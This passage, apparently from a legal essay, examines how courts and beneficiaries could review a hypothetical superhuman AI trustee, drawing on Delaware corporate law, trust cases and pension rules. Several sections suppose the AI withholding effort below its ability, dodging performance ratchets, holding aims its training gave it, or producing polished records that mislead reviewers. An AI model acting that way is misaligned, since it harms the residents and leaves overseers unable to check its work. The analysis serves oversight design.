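Some evidence supports the criticism. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are Fairness Opinions Fair?*, found that 80 percent of the companies being bought in their sample of mergers obtained a fairness opinion, as did 37 percent of the buyers. An opinion obtained by the company being bought made no difference to the outcome of the deal. Buyers that obtained one paid lower premiums, so the opinions may have some use, but those buyers may also have been more careful in other ways. Trans Union was the company being bought,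 so the finding of no difference is the relevant one for a board in its position.

Still, the Trans Union directors could have asked Van Gorkom where the $55 came from, and an honest answer would have revealed that nobody had valued the company. A layperson can ask that question and understand the answer. Paperwork is weaker evidence of care when the trustee is an AI. A fairness opinion at least costs money and puts a bank's name on a number. An AI system could write 1,000 pages of analysis for any decision at almost no cost, so careless and careful systems would both have impressive files.

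### Delaware makes review more lenient

In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court extended the strict treatment of controlling shareholders in a case about the dating company Match's separation from its parent, IAC. One of the three members of the committee that negotiated the separation was not independent of IAC. The lower court thought an independent majority was enough. According to Delaware Litigation, the Supreme Court disagreed and held that a controller who wants business judgment review must meet every condition from *MFW*, even when it is not buying out the other shareholders.

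The legislature responded within a year by enacting Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on 25 March 2025. Many people saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of moving to other states, Cooley reports in *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). For most deals with a controlling shareholder, one of the two approvals is now enough, either by an informed committee of directors with no stake in the deal or by an informed vote of shareholders with no stake in it. A deal that takes the company private needs both. If the parties meet the conditions, a court can't award damages against the directors, officers or controller, or order other remedies such as undoing the deal, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

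Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder suing over a $117 million asset purchase between Clearway Energy and its controlling shareholder, soon challenged the law. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he argued that SB 21 took away powers that the state constitution gives to the Court of Chancery, and that it wiped out claims shareholders already had. SB 21 does apply to past deals, except those already in court by 17 February 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on 27 February 2026.

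The episode shows why it matters who chooses the standard of review. Controlling shareholders can often arrange for a company to move to another state, so Delaware has a reason to keep them happy. The company operating an AI trustee might be able to choose a lenient jurisdiction in the same way, and a very capable trustee could advise it on which one.

### Deference in trust law

In trust law, which has no graded levels of deference, a court starts with the document that created the trust, as Putnam did when he relied on McLean's will in *Amory*. If the document leaves a decision to the trustee's discretion, the court intervenes only to prevent abuse. A trustee abuses its discretion if it acts dishonestly or from an improper motive, fails to use its judgment at all, or goes beyond the bounds of reasonable judgment.

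The US Supreme Court applied this approach to employee benefits in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989). Firestone had sold its plastics division, and workers who kept their jobs under the new owner asked for severance pay. Firestone, which ran the severance plan itself and would have paid the benefits out of its own money, refused. The Court held that a judge should decide such a claim without deferring to the plan's administrator, unless the plan gives the administrator discretion to decide who qualifies or to interpret the terms. If it does, the judge should defer, but should count any conflict of interest as a factor in deciding whether the administrator abused its discretion. Employers responded by adding grants of discretion to their plans, and a single sentence could be enough to secure deference.

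*Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008) shows how the conflict factor works. MetLife had a conflict of interest because it both decided and paid claims under the Sears disability plan. It encouraged Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a serious heart condition, to tell the Social Security Administration that she could not work, and the agency agreed with her. MetLife received most of her back payment, then rejected her claim under the plan on the ground that she could do a desk job. It also emphasised a medical report that favoured refusal and did not give its own experts all the evidence.

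The Supreme Court held that MetLife's double role was a conflict even though MetLife was a professional insurer. The conflict did not change the standard of review or shift the burden of proof. The Court said a conflict should count for more when it is likely to have affected the decision, and for less when the administrator has taken steps to prevent this, such as separating the staff who decide claims from those who manage the company's finances. If the other considerations are closely balanced, the conflict can decide the case. Chief Justice Roberts would have considered the conflict only where there was evidence that it had influenced the denial of benefits.

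Delaware's treatment of conflicts is easier to predict than *Glenn*'s, because a controller who buys out other shareholders knows in advance that it will have to prove fairness. Under *Glenn*, a judge can adjust for a small conflict but has to estimate how much it mattered. That is difficult even with an insurer, whose staff can testify about how they handled a claim. Under the same rule, a reviewer of a superhuman trustee would have to estimate how much a conflict influenced reasoning she could not follow, so Delaware's approach would suit her better.

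### A presumption of prudence for pension plans

The US government wants judges to defer more to the people who choose pension investments. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives*, a rule proposed in March 2026, covers 401(k)s and similar plans, in which workers choose from a menu of investments chosen by their employer or another fiduciary. One aim is to make it easier to add private equity, cryptocurrency and other unconventional assets to the menu. National Law Review's *DOL Unveils Proposed Rule to Remove Restrictions on Alternative Investments* reports that the Department is also concerned about litigation. Since 2016, it notes, workers have filed more than 500 lawsuits over fees, and employers have paid more than $1 billion to settle.

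Under the proposal, courts would presume that a fiduciary had been prudent if it objectively, thoroughly and analytically considered the relevant factors. The Department lists six that will usually be relevant: performance, fees, liquidity (how easily people can get their money out), valuation, benchmarks and complexity. According to Mondaq's *DOL’s Proposed Safe Harbor For Retirement Plan Fiduciaries Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives*, a fiduciary would have to compare a reasonable number of alternatives but would not have to pick the cheapest.

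Of the six factors, complexity is the closest to the competence gap. In a 1996 letter about derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset), the Department wrote that fiduciaries must get enough information to understand such an investment before they buy it. In a 2020 letter about private equity, it told them to consider whether they had the necessary skills or needed professional help. In both letters, the Department was worried that the fiduciary would not understand what it was buying. A superhuman trustee would understand, but the residents and the judge would not, and the trustee could satisfy all six factors without making its decisions any easier for them to understand.

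The presumption also has gaps when the fiduciary is human. Mondaq's *US Department Of Labor Issues Groundbreaking Proposed Rule On Prudence Considerations* points out that it would cover the selection of an investment but not the continuing duty to monitor it, and would not change the duty of loyalty. Few cases would end sooner, because plaintiffs usually know nothing about the process when they sue. For some factors, a fiduciary could also rely on what the investment's managers tell it, according to Mondaq's *DOL Issues Proposal Outlining New Views On Investment Prudence*, even though those managers have an interest in selling the investment.

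There is also no settled way to assess some of the factors. Money Talks News' *Trump's Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* describes a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The GAO found no agreed benchmark for private equity, and found that the Department had not issued specific guidance on basics such as how private equity is valued. A fiduciary could therefore earn the presumption by conscientiously considering a question that has no accepted answer.

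The Department sent the final version to the White House for review on 5 November 2026. It had not released the text four days later, according to HedgeCo's *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), so the six factors could still change. Judges may also resist a presumption of prudence, because ERISA does not explicitly contain one and, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

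### What deference takes for granted

Courts can afford to be lenient with company directors partly because other things keep directors in check. The business judgment rule works best when:

- the directors have no conflict of interest;
- rivals can outbid the company, take it over or replace its managers;
- the owners can sell their shares or vote;
- the directors gain when the owners gain.

It would be hard to establish that an AI trustee had no conflict of interest. The system has no relatives or retirement to provide for, but its operator may have interests of its own. Suppose that in the invented case the operator's data centres had agreed to buy cheap electricity from the new energy plant. The operator would then be on both sides of the deal, as Signal was. A reviewer could discover this from contracts and ownership records without understanding the forecast, but it would be harder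 for her to discover whether training had given the system aims that differed from the residents'.

Other companies could offer rival AI trustees, which could criticise the energy investment or bid to manage the fund. But two copies of the same model are hardly rivals, and different models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

The residents are worse placed than shareholders because they can't sell their interest in the fund. They also can't spread their risk as an investor with shares in 50 companies can, and investors' ability to do that is one of the usual reasons for letting directors take chances. The residents might have a vote, but Trans Union's shareholders had one too, and the court gave it no weight because the board had not informed them properly. With a superhuman trustee, even complete disclosure might leave voters uninformed.

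As for a shared interest in success, Van Gorkom stood to receive about $4.1 million for his shares, so he had a reason to want a good price, though he also had a reason to want a quick sale before he retired. An AI trustee has no shares or savings to lose. The residents could tie the operator's fee to the fund's returns, but this would reward the operator for raising the measured return even when that doesn't benefit the residents.

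Beneficiaries of ordinary trusts can't usually sell or vote either. Trust law compensates for this with very strict loyalty rules, like the one that made the trustee in *Keech v Sandford* give up his profits. These rules are a better model for an AI trustee than the business judgment rule.

Delaware's alternative, in which independent people approve a conflicted deal, would run into a different problem because the approval must also be informed. A committee of residents would be independent of the trustee but could not understand a forecast that no human can recompute. A committee of AI systems might understand it, but somebody would have to show that the systems were independent of the trustee.

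### Whether a more competent trustee should get more deference

The case for deferring more is that a reviewer who disagrees with someone much better at the task is probably wrong. Suppose there are two options, and the trustee picks the better one 95 percent of the time and the reviewer 60 percent. If their errors are independent, the trustee is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.95 × 0.4 = 38 percent of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 percent. So when they disagree, the trustee is right 38 times out of 41, or 93 percent of the time. Overruling it would make sense only if accepting a bad decision did at least about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

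This calculation assumes the trustee is loyal. Suppose instead that it has a 20 percent chance of being disloyal, and that a disloyal trustee picks the better option for the beneficiaries only 10 percent of the time. The trustee's overall success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 78 percent. It is still right in 70 percent of disagreements, but overruling it now makes sense if accepting a bad decision is at least about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a good one, which is a much easier condition to meet. These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly small doubt about loyalty can outweigh a large advantage in skill.

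A more competent trustee could also do more damage if it were disloyal, and hide it better. It could choose proposals whose faults the reviewer was least likely to notice, and her success rate would then fall below 60 percent in the cases where she needed it most. The argument for deferring more is therefore convincing only to the extent that somebody has checked the trustee's loyalty by other means.

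Delaware's most and least deferential standards would both do little to help the residents. Under the business judgment rule, they would have to prove gross negligence in a forecast they can't recompute, and would almost certainly fail. Under entire fairness, the trustee would have to prove to people who can't check the proof that $3 billion was a fair price. It would either lose every time, however good its decisions were, or win by being persuasive.

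The residents would do better to base their deference on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. They could defer almost completely on small trades in assets that are easy to sell, and require advance approval for anything as large as the energy investment, which used 30 percent of the fund. They should not defer at all on decisions that would give the trustee more power or make it harder to replace, because a mistake there could stop them from correcting any others.

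## Setting the level of skill the trustee must show

However much deference a trustee gets, the reviewer needs to know how much skill to expect from it. Courts start with the standard of an ordinary prudent person and raise it for more capable trustees, but don't lower it for weaker ones. According to the law firm Weightmans' *Trustee Duties of Skill and Care*, English trustees can't use their own limitations as an excuse, but a court may expect more of a trust company or other professional.

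### The rules on special skills

Two American model laws, the Uniform Trust Code (section 806) and the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (section 2(f)), contain nearly the same rule. Under Maine's version of section 806, the Maine Legislature's *Trustee's skills*, a trustee that has "special skills or expertise", or was appointed because it claimed to have them, must use them. Texas's version of section 2(f), in Justia's *2009 Texas Code*, has almost identical wording. A retired bond trader who becomes the trustee of her nephew's trust would breach this duty if she managed his bonds like an amateur, even if nobody else in the family could have done better.

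Not every state goes this far. Under the Utah statute in Justia's *Trustee's skills* (2011), the duty covered only trustees chosen for the skills they claimed, so a bond trader who never mentioned her career would not have had it. A text from the Florida House of Representatives combines the duty to use special skills with the principle that the prudent investor rule is "a test of conduct and not of resulting performance", so a skilled trustee there must use its skill but doesn't have to get a skilled trustee's results.

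Section 1 of the Trustee Act 2000, in *Part I The Duty of Care*, sets a broader rule for English law. Trustees must show reasonable care and skill, and what is reasonable depends partly on any special knowledge or experience they have or claim to have. For a trustee in business, it also depends on what people can reasonably expect of that kind of business, so a professional can't escape liability by being less skilled than others in its profession. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in a joint report with the Scottish Law Commission, thought this rule probably just wrote down what judges already required. The Scottish commission did not join the recommendation, and knew of no direct Scottish authority for holding paid trustees to a higher standard than unpaid ones.

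ERISA requires a pension fiduciary to use the care and skill of a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters". A fiduciary who knows nothing about investing must therefore show the skill of someone familiar with it. But the wording does not explicitly require more of a fiduciary who is more skilled than that person.

### Bartlett v Barclays Bank

The best-known English statement of the higher standard is in *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), a High Court case. The bank was sole trustee of a trust that held 99.8 percent of the shares in a family property company. Two surveyors, an accountant and a solicitor sat on the company's board, but nobody from the bank did.

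The bank wanted to raise cash, so it considered selling shares in the company to the public. Merchant bankers advised that the sale would go much better if the company developed property as well as managing it. The bank agreed, as long as the beneficiaries' income did not suffer. The board then bought into a site near the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, at prices above the investment value of the buildings. To profit, the company needed to get planning permission, find financing and persuade the site's many other owners to sell or join in. It never got permission, and the trust lost a large sum.

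The bank was at fault for failing to find out what the directors were doing and stop them, though it had not planned the development itself. It read the annual accounts and the chairman's report and sent someone to the annual meeting. An ordinary shareholder could have done as much, but the bank controlled the company. The judge, Brightman, held that it should have arranged to receive enough information to step in, such as board minutes, monthly accounts or quarterly reports. He found that the directors were reasonable people who would have followed the bank's wishes. The bank could also have had the company sell its interest in the project later, at little or no loss.

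Brightman ordered the bank to compensate the trust, but let it deduct the profit from another speculative development, in Guildford. Trustees can't usually set a gain from one breach against a loss from another. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd* (2025) that *Bartlett* was an exception because the bank had acted in good faith and both projects resulted from one continuing failure by the bank to stop the directors' policy.

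Brightman thought that a trust company owed more than ordinary prudence because it had trained staff, financial information and daily practice, and because it advertised itself as "above ordinary mortals". A professional who claims a skill and then neglects to use it breaks his contract, and Brightman saw no reason to treat a professional trustee differently. He thought it would be unjust to expect as much from a relative who took the job out of family duty, probably unpaid.

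However, the bank's lawyer did not dispute the higher standard, and it did not affect the result because Brightman held that the bank had failed by either standard. Any sensible person who owned nearly all of a company would have asked what its directors were doing. A judge could see this without knowing how to develop property, so the case is weak evidence that courts can detect a failure to use exceptional skill.

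Some trust deeds contain "anti-Bartlett clauses", which relieve the trustee of the duty to supervise companies the trust owns. According to Carey Olsen's *Anti-Bartlett clause upheld* (2019), Hong Kong's highest court enforced one in 2019 and cleared a trustee that a lower court had found negligent. The operator of an AI trustee could ask for a similar clause, and the residents might not realise what they were giving up.

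### How courts find the expert level

Expert witnesses usually tell judges what a skilled trustee would have done by describing the customs of the profession. The best-known English rules on how much weight to give those customs come from medical cases.

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had not given him a relaxant drug, and doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body" of doctors accepts as proper. He added that a doctor needs only the skill of an ordinary competent practitioner, not the highest skill (passage reproduced in isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*). The jury found for the hospital.

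This test depends on who counts as a peer. In an appeal reported by the Estates Gazette, the court compared picture valuers with general practitioners, not specialists, and ruled in the valuers' favour. It also accepted that a valuer could be wrong without being negligent.

If courts judged professionals only by their profession's custom, they would have to excuse carelessness that the whole profession shared. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited the reliance on custom in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. The doctor should have come, but she said that she would not have put a tube into his airway anyway. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor could have made that choice. The Lords held that a judge may reject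 the opinion of a body of experts if it can't withstand logical analysis, for instance because the experts have not weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected judges to do this rarely, and the boy's family lost.

Courts show professional trustees a similar tolerance. In *Daniel v Tee*, a trust run by three trustees from a law firm lost money when technology shares crashed, and two beneficiaries claimed £1.5 million, according to HSF Kramer's *professional trustees avoid liability for investment losses* (2016). On an adviser's recommendation, the trustees had chosen a portfolio with at least 80 percent in shares. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Breach of trust* reports that they may have been at fault in thinking this suited the trust. But the judge was not persuaded that "no reasonable trustee" could have invested as much in technology at the time, so the trustees did not have to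 pay.

English courts have been inconsistent about the standard they apply to professionals who are more skilled than their peers. In *Wimpey Construction UK Ltd v D V Poole* (1984), a professional had claimed unusually high skill, but the judge still applied the standard of an ordinary competent practitioner. That is hard to reconcile with Brightman's reliance on what trust companies advertise, although Barclays was a trustee and the defendant in *Wimpey* was not. Courts are stricter about knowledge. Under the principle in *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care*, professionals must act on what they actually know, even if an ordinary colleague would have known less.

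### A trustee without peers

Section 806 seems to suit a superhuman trustee well because it requires a trustee with special skills to use them. Performing like a good human manager would not be enough, though it would be under *Wimpey* and perhaps under ERISA. But to enforce section 806, a reviewer has to know what the trustee's skill should have produced. Other bond traders could say how the retired trader should have managed her nephew's bonds, but no human could say what the superhuman trustee should have done.

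The trustee could also fall far short of its ability and still look excellent. Suppose that in the invented case it could earn 9 percent a year but earns only 6 percent, while the best human managers earn 5 percent. Over 20 years it would turn the $10 billion fund into about $32 billion. The residents would probably be delighted to have $5.5 billion more than the best human managers could have earned for them, even though they would have $24 billion less than they should have had.

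Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, and Tracz, in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule* (2026), avoid the problem by assuming that the trustee is human. They consider whether human trustees may use AI under prudent investor rules. Palkowski thinks they probably may, if they choose the system carefully, define its task and review its work. He notes that the system need not meet the trustee's standard of care, and that its opacity may make it harder for the trustee to prove that they chose it carefully. A court could compare such a trustee with other humans who use AI. They could describe how they select and monitor a system, but they couldn't say whether it had used its full ability.

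Other proposals set standards for the AI system itself. Marks reports that Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin see AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". Ayres and Balkin would have courts apply objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind, including fiduciary standards when a system does a fiduciary's work. The reviewer would then not have to decide what an AI intended, but she would still need to know what a reasonable AI would have done in its place.

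Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) suggests one way to set the level. If a supplier can show that its system is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would have courts ask whether the system acted negligently, instead of making the supplier pay for every injury. Once such systems were safer than people and practical to use, he would hold people to the systems' standard. The idea works for self-driving cars because they make millions of similar journeys, and a regulator can count the crashes. A trustee makes too few investments like the $3 billion energy plant for anyone to calculate a normal rate of failure.

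### Possible yardsticks

A reviewer could require the trustee to do at least as well as **the best human managers**. Human witnesses could describe this standard, and a trustee that fell below it would need a good explanation. But the standard is only a minimum, and the trustee in the example above would meet it every year while wasting a third of its potential return. It is also unreliable for judging individual decisions, because the best human might have rejected the energy plant for reasons that a better investor would know were wrong.

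The reviewer could give a second AI system the information available in year 5, but not the trustee's decision or anything that happened later, and ask it what to do. She could repeat this 100 times with slightly different instructions. If the second system put less than 5 percent of the fund into the plant in 97 of the runs, the trustee would have to explain why it had put in 30 percent. The second system's answers would be the closest substitute for the "responsible body" of opinion in *Bolam*.

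However, 100 answers from one model are not 100 independent opinions. Like a rival trustee, the second system might share the trustee's mistakes. If it were less capable, it might disagree only because it had missed something. If its training data included news about the plant, it would also have the benefit of hindsight. And the reviewer would have to trust that the second system was using its full ability.

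Reviewers could judge the trustee against its own past performance. A sudden decline might show that it had stopped using its skill, and reviewers could notice this without understanding its methods. But markets change, so a decline may have an innocent cause. And if the trustee had held back from the start, poor work would look normal. Another problem is what economists call the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers avoided exceeding their production targets by much because planners would raise the targets the next year. An AI trustee judged against its best year would have a similar reason to avoid a very good one. Finally, if the trustee had never bought anything like the energy plant, reviewers could learn little from its record about that purchase.

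A court can set the standard by what the trustee claims about itself. Brightman relied on the superior ability that trust companies generally claim, though he had not seen the bank's own advertisements. Section 806 applies to trustees appointed because they claimed special skills. Companies must make impressive claims to win business, which stops them from setting the standard too low. But such claims are usually too vague to test a particular decision, and a company that expects courts to enforce its claims will make them vaguer. A judge couldn't work out how much the system should have paid for the plant even from a precise claim, such as that it beats 99 percent of fund managers.

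Marks would set an AI's duty of care according to what it was built to do and what it can actually do. This is fairer than relying on claims alone, because a company could not lower the standard by advertising a capable system modestly. It also requires somebody to measure what the system can do, and a system that performed badly in the tests would be held to a lower standard. Marks would also stop companies from disclaiming their fiduciary duties in standard terms of service.

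The skill of the best human is the safest of these standards to enforce, because people can check it without trusting an AI. The residents could use a second system to find decisions that need explaining, but treating disagreement between the two systems as proof of a breach would be rash.

### What a higher duty is worth if nobody can detect a breach

A duty to achieve superhuman results would do little for the residents, because they could almost never prove how much better the results should have been. This is hard to prove even against a human trustee. Georgina Nestle inherited a trust fund managed by National Westminster Bank, which was worth about £54,000 in 1922 and £269,203 in 1986. She claimed that proper investment would have made it worth well over £1 million, and she sought the difference from the bank, according to the judgment published on BAILII. In 1992 the Court of Appeal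 accepted that the bank had fallen short, notably by failing to review the investments regularly, but she lost because she could not prove that its failings had cost her money. Past share prices were available in her case, and other bankers could testify. The residents would have no similar trustee to compare with theirs, and no one who could testify about what such a trustee would have done.

A duty that is hard to enforce also does little to deter breaches. To use invented figures, suppose the operator of the AI trustee could save $20 million a year by giving it less computing time for each decision, and that this would cost the fund $300 million a year. If the residents had a 1 percent chance of discovering the breach and recovering their loss, the operator could expect to pay $3 million, so the breach would be profitable. The chance would have to be above about 7 percent to make it unprofitable.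 This calculation applies only if the operator makes the choice. If the system withheld effort because its training had given it other aims, the threat of making the operator pay might not influence it.

But a higher duty can still cover things people can check. A reviewer can't tell whether the forecast was as good as it could have been, but she may be able to find out whether the operator used an older version of the system for the residents than for its other clients, or gave it less computing time or worse data. The residents could write a ban on these practices into the trust deed, so that a breach would not depend on anyone's view of the forecast. This would catch an operator that saved money at the residents' expense, but not a system that had every resource it needed and still produced a worse forecast than it could have.

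The principle that professionals must act on what they know would also be useful, because an AI trustee may know much that no human manager would. Suppose its files showed that it had given the plant a 40 percent chance of never making a profit, and had then invested 30 percent of the fund without considering a smaller stake. The trustee could not defend itself by showing that human managers would have thought the plant was safe. A judge could demand an explanation without being able to recalculate the 40 percent, just as Brightman could see that the bank should have asked questions.

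## Getting the record and checking that it is true

A judge could question the AI trustee about a 40 percent chance of failure only if she had seen the file containing that figure. The law gives beneficiaries a good deal of information about what a trustee has done, but often much less about why. A reviewer who obtains the whole record must still check whether it is true.

### What beneficiaries can demand

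Many American states have adopted section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code. Vermont's version, the Vermont General Assembly's *Duty to inform and report*, requires a trustee to keep "qualified" beneficiaries (roughly, those who can receive money now and those next in line) reasonably informed about how it is running the trust, and to tell them the facts they need to protect their interests. The trustee must also answer requests for information promptly unless that would be unreasonable. The Maine Legislature's *Duty to inform and report* also requires the trustee to give a copy of the document that created the trust to any beneficiary who asks for one. Trustees also send regular reports. An older Utah statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Duty to inform and report*, required these to list the trust's assets and, if feasible, their market values.

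The residents in the invented case would learn from such reports what the trustee had paid for its stake in the energy plant and what the stake was now worth. They might not learn anything about the forecast behind the purchase or the alternatives the trustee rejected.

In a "silent" trust, the trustee tells the beneficiaries little or nothing. Parents sometimes want this so that a teenager won't grow up counting on an inheritance. The Utah Legislature's *Duty to inform and report*, in force since May 2025, lets the person who sets up a trust remove the duty to inform. A silent trustee takes some risk, because beneficiaries may be able to challenge a decision many years later if nobody told them about it. But people can't complain about a decision they never heard of, so silence can prevent a review from starting. The residents' trust deed should forbid silence, even if local law allows it.

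In England and many other places, access to trust documents is up to the court. The leading case is *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003), an appeal from the Isle of Man decided by the Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from several British territories and Commonwealth countries. Vitali Schmidt, an executive of the Russian oil company Lukoil, died unexpectedly in Moscow in 1997. Two trusts he had helped set up had received more than $105 million. His son Vadim, who was 19, obtained about $14.6 million for the estate and believed much more was due. Parts of the documents he received were blotted out, and the accountants Ernst & Young listed gaps and inconsistencies in them.

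Older cases had treated trust documents as the beneficiaries' property. On that theory Vadim had no right to see them, because he could only hope the trustee would choose to pay him. The Privy Council held that access doesn't depend on ownership and that courts can order it under their general power to supervise trusts. A judge can therefore grant access to someone who only hopes to benefit, or refuse it to someone with a fixed share. The judge also decides which documents to include and what safeguards to impose, such as blacking out passages or having a professional inspect the documents.

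Courts are still working out how far this extends. Wilberforce Chambers' *Jersey Conference 2026* (2026) describes a Guernsey appeal from August 2025 in which the applicant was not a beneficiary, but the trustee had the power to make him one. The court turned him down, saying that someone in his position would ordinarily need at least a strong expectation of being made a beneficiary.

Professional inspection would suit an AI trustee. Few residents could understand its raw logs, and publishing them would let other investors copy or exploit its plans. The court could choose engineers and accountants to read everything and report back.

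### Why trustees can keep their reasons to themselves

English courts have let trustees withhold their reasons since at least 1851. The best-known authority is the Court of Appeal's 1964 decision in *Re Londonderry's Settlement*. The seventh Marquess of Londonderry had put colliery shares into a trust in 1934, and his trustees could divide the money as they chose among 22 of his descendants. When they decided to distribute the remaining capital, his daughter, Lady Helen Walsh, thought her portion too small. The trustees gave her the accounts and the records of their grants, but refused to hand over their minutes and correspondence. Before the case reached the Court of Appeal, a judge ordered them to disclose nearly everything.

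The Court of Appeal reversed this order. Lord Justice Harman thought nobody would agree to be a trustee if beneficiaries could question his motives. He warned that if minutes were open to inspection, cautious trustees would "commit nothing to paper or destroy everything from meeting to meeting." Lord Justice Danckwerts thought trustees who must choose between relatives need to do so in confidence. Lord Justice Salmon pointed out that a court can't overturn an honest decision within the trustees' powers, so their reasons are irrelevant to it, and that explanations would embitter the family. He also thought it absurd that trustees could keep a reason secret only if none of them wrote it down.

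The rule has exceptions. The trustees had to show Lady Helen any written legal advice about how they could lawfully use their powers. If trustees choose to give reasons, a court can consider whether the reasons are sound. And if a beneficiary sues them for acting in bad faith, they must hand over the relevant documents like any other defendant. This last exception is hard to use because the beneficiary needs grounds for alleging bad faith before she sees the documents most likely to prove it. American pension plaintiffs face a similar problem before discovery.

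Critics think the rule makes trustees too hard to hold to account. In a 1992 Australian case, Justice Michael Kirby dismissed the older English decisions as outdated paternalism. Mr Justice Briggs responded in the English High Court case *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008). He accepted that confidentiality could hide the failings of bad trustees, but held that *Londonderry* was still good law. Trustees may need confidentiality to ask, for instance, whether a beneficiary has a fatal illness that he doesn't know about. Briggs also worried that disclosure could lead to costly lawsuits and discourage relatives from serving as unpaid trustees. He thought the risk of abuse was manageable because a court can override the confidentiality. Wilberforce Chambers report that Jersey's trust statute has a similar compromise, under which trustees needn't normally disclose their deliberations but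 a court may order them to.

Few of these reasons apply to the energy investment. The operator of an AI trustee is a paid business, and the trustee had no family secrets to weigh when it bought the plant. *Londonderry* was also about how to divide money between relatives, and the trustees there were willing to disclose papers about managing the property. Moffett (2018) reports that in *Lewis v Tamplin* an English court has since qualified the rule, because not all trustee decisions are alike. But another English judge applied the rule to a pension trustee in the 1990s, so the operator might still rely on it. The residents would be safer with a clause in the trust deed that gives their reviewers access to the trustee's reasons.

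### A good record, and what courts do about gaps

A trustee should write its record when it makes the decision, before anyone knows the result. According to AGPLAW, a law firm, minutes and resolutions should show that the trustees identified the relevant matters. For a decision as large as the energy investment, a useful record would also include:

- the data and advice that the trustee used, in their original form;
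- the alternatives it considered, including a smaller stake;
- its estimate of what could go wrong, with probabilities;
- any disagreement, and how the trustee dealt with it;
- any interest that the operator had in the outcome.

The reviewer can test each item. She can ask the author of a report whether the trustee quoted it accurately. She can notice when the record lists no alternatives and ask why, just as a layperson could have noticed that the Trans Union board in *Van Gorkom* had no valuation. A record of disagreement is useful because it points her to the weakest parts of the argument, and because a trustee that only wanted to look careful would probably leave it out.

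Courts can fill some gaps in the record from other evidence. The Privy Council's *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another (The Bahamas)* (2025) concerned a family trust whose trustee, Grampian, moved about 98 percent of the assets, or $402 million, into new trusts in 2006 and 2009. The new trusts excluded the beneficiary Ashley Dawson-Damer, who didn't find out until 2013. Grampian argued in its defence that the company that set up the trust in 1992 had wanted the money kept mainly for the next generation. The typed minutes of the company's meeting didn't record this, though handwritten notes mentioned a "long term fund". All three of the company's directors had died by the trial. The judge inferred what they had wanted from other documents and from witnesses, some of whom had been at the meeting, and the Privy Council upheld his finding.

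Grampian had also made only a cursory assessment of Dawson-Damer's circumstances, using old information from people who disliked her and had relied on newspaper reports. The Privy Council held that this was a breach of duty, but let the transfers stand. Dawson-Damer was wealthy, Grampian had kept back 2 percent of the fund as a safety net for her, and the court was satisfied that a proper inquiry would not have led to a different decision.

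Courts are stricter about missing accounts. If a trustee says it spent $50,000 of the trust's money on a new roof but has no invoice, a court may refuse to allow the expense. American courts can resolve doubts against a trustee who kept poor accounts, because the trustee could have prevented those doubts.

A lack of recorded reasons can protect a trustee, although missing accounts hurt it. In the 1851 case, which the High Court quotes, the Lord Chancellor said that if trustees state only that they have met, considered and decided, a court has no way to say that they failed in their duty. He thought it was often wisest for trustees to say no more than this.

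Missing reasons should also count against the operator of an AI trustee. A volunteer trustee may have an excuse for sparse minutes, since he has to write them in his evenings, but a computer can save an AI trustee's working papers automatically and cheaply. If the log for the week of the energy purchase has disappeared, the reviewer should assume it contained something unfavourable unless the operator can show otherwise.

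### What a clean record proves

The value of a clean record, meaning one without visible gaps or faults, depends on how often a careless trustee could produce one. Suppose a reviewer starts out 80 percent confident that a trustee is careful, and that careful trustees produce a clean record 95 percent of the time and careless ones 30 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such trustees, 760 of the 800 careful ones and 60 of the 200 careless ones would have clean records. Careful trustees would therefore account for 760 of the 820 clean records, so a clean record should raise the reviewer's confidence to about 93 percent.

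Now suppose that careless trustees get software that writes excellent minutes, so that 94 percent of them also have clean records. There are then 188 careless trustees with clean records, and still 760 careful ones. The reviewer's confidence that a trustee with a clean record is careful is 760 ÷ 948, or about 80 percent, which is about what it was before she saw the record.

A faulty record also loses most of its value as evidence. In the first case, 40 careful trustees and 140 careless ones would have faulty records, so finding faults should cut her confidence that a trustee is careful from 80 to 22 percent. In the second case, the numbers are 40 and 12, and her confidence should fall only to 77 percent.

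The reviewer can recover some of this lost value by checking entries against sources that the trustee doesn't control, such as bank statements or the files of a firm that appraised the plant. Suppose 10 percent of the entries in careless trustees' clean-looking records are false, and none of the entries in careful trustees' records are. If she checks 20 entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry in a careless trustee's record is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Only about 23 of the 188 careless trustees would pass, so her confidence that a trustee who passes is careful should rise to 97 percent. If only 1 percent of the entries were false, though, the same check would catch 18 percent of the careless trustees, and her confidence in a trustee who passed would rise to only 83 percent.

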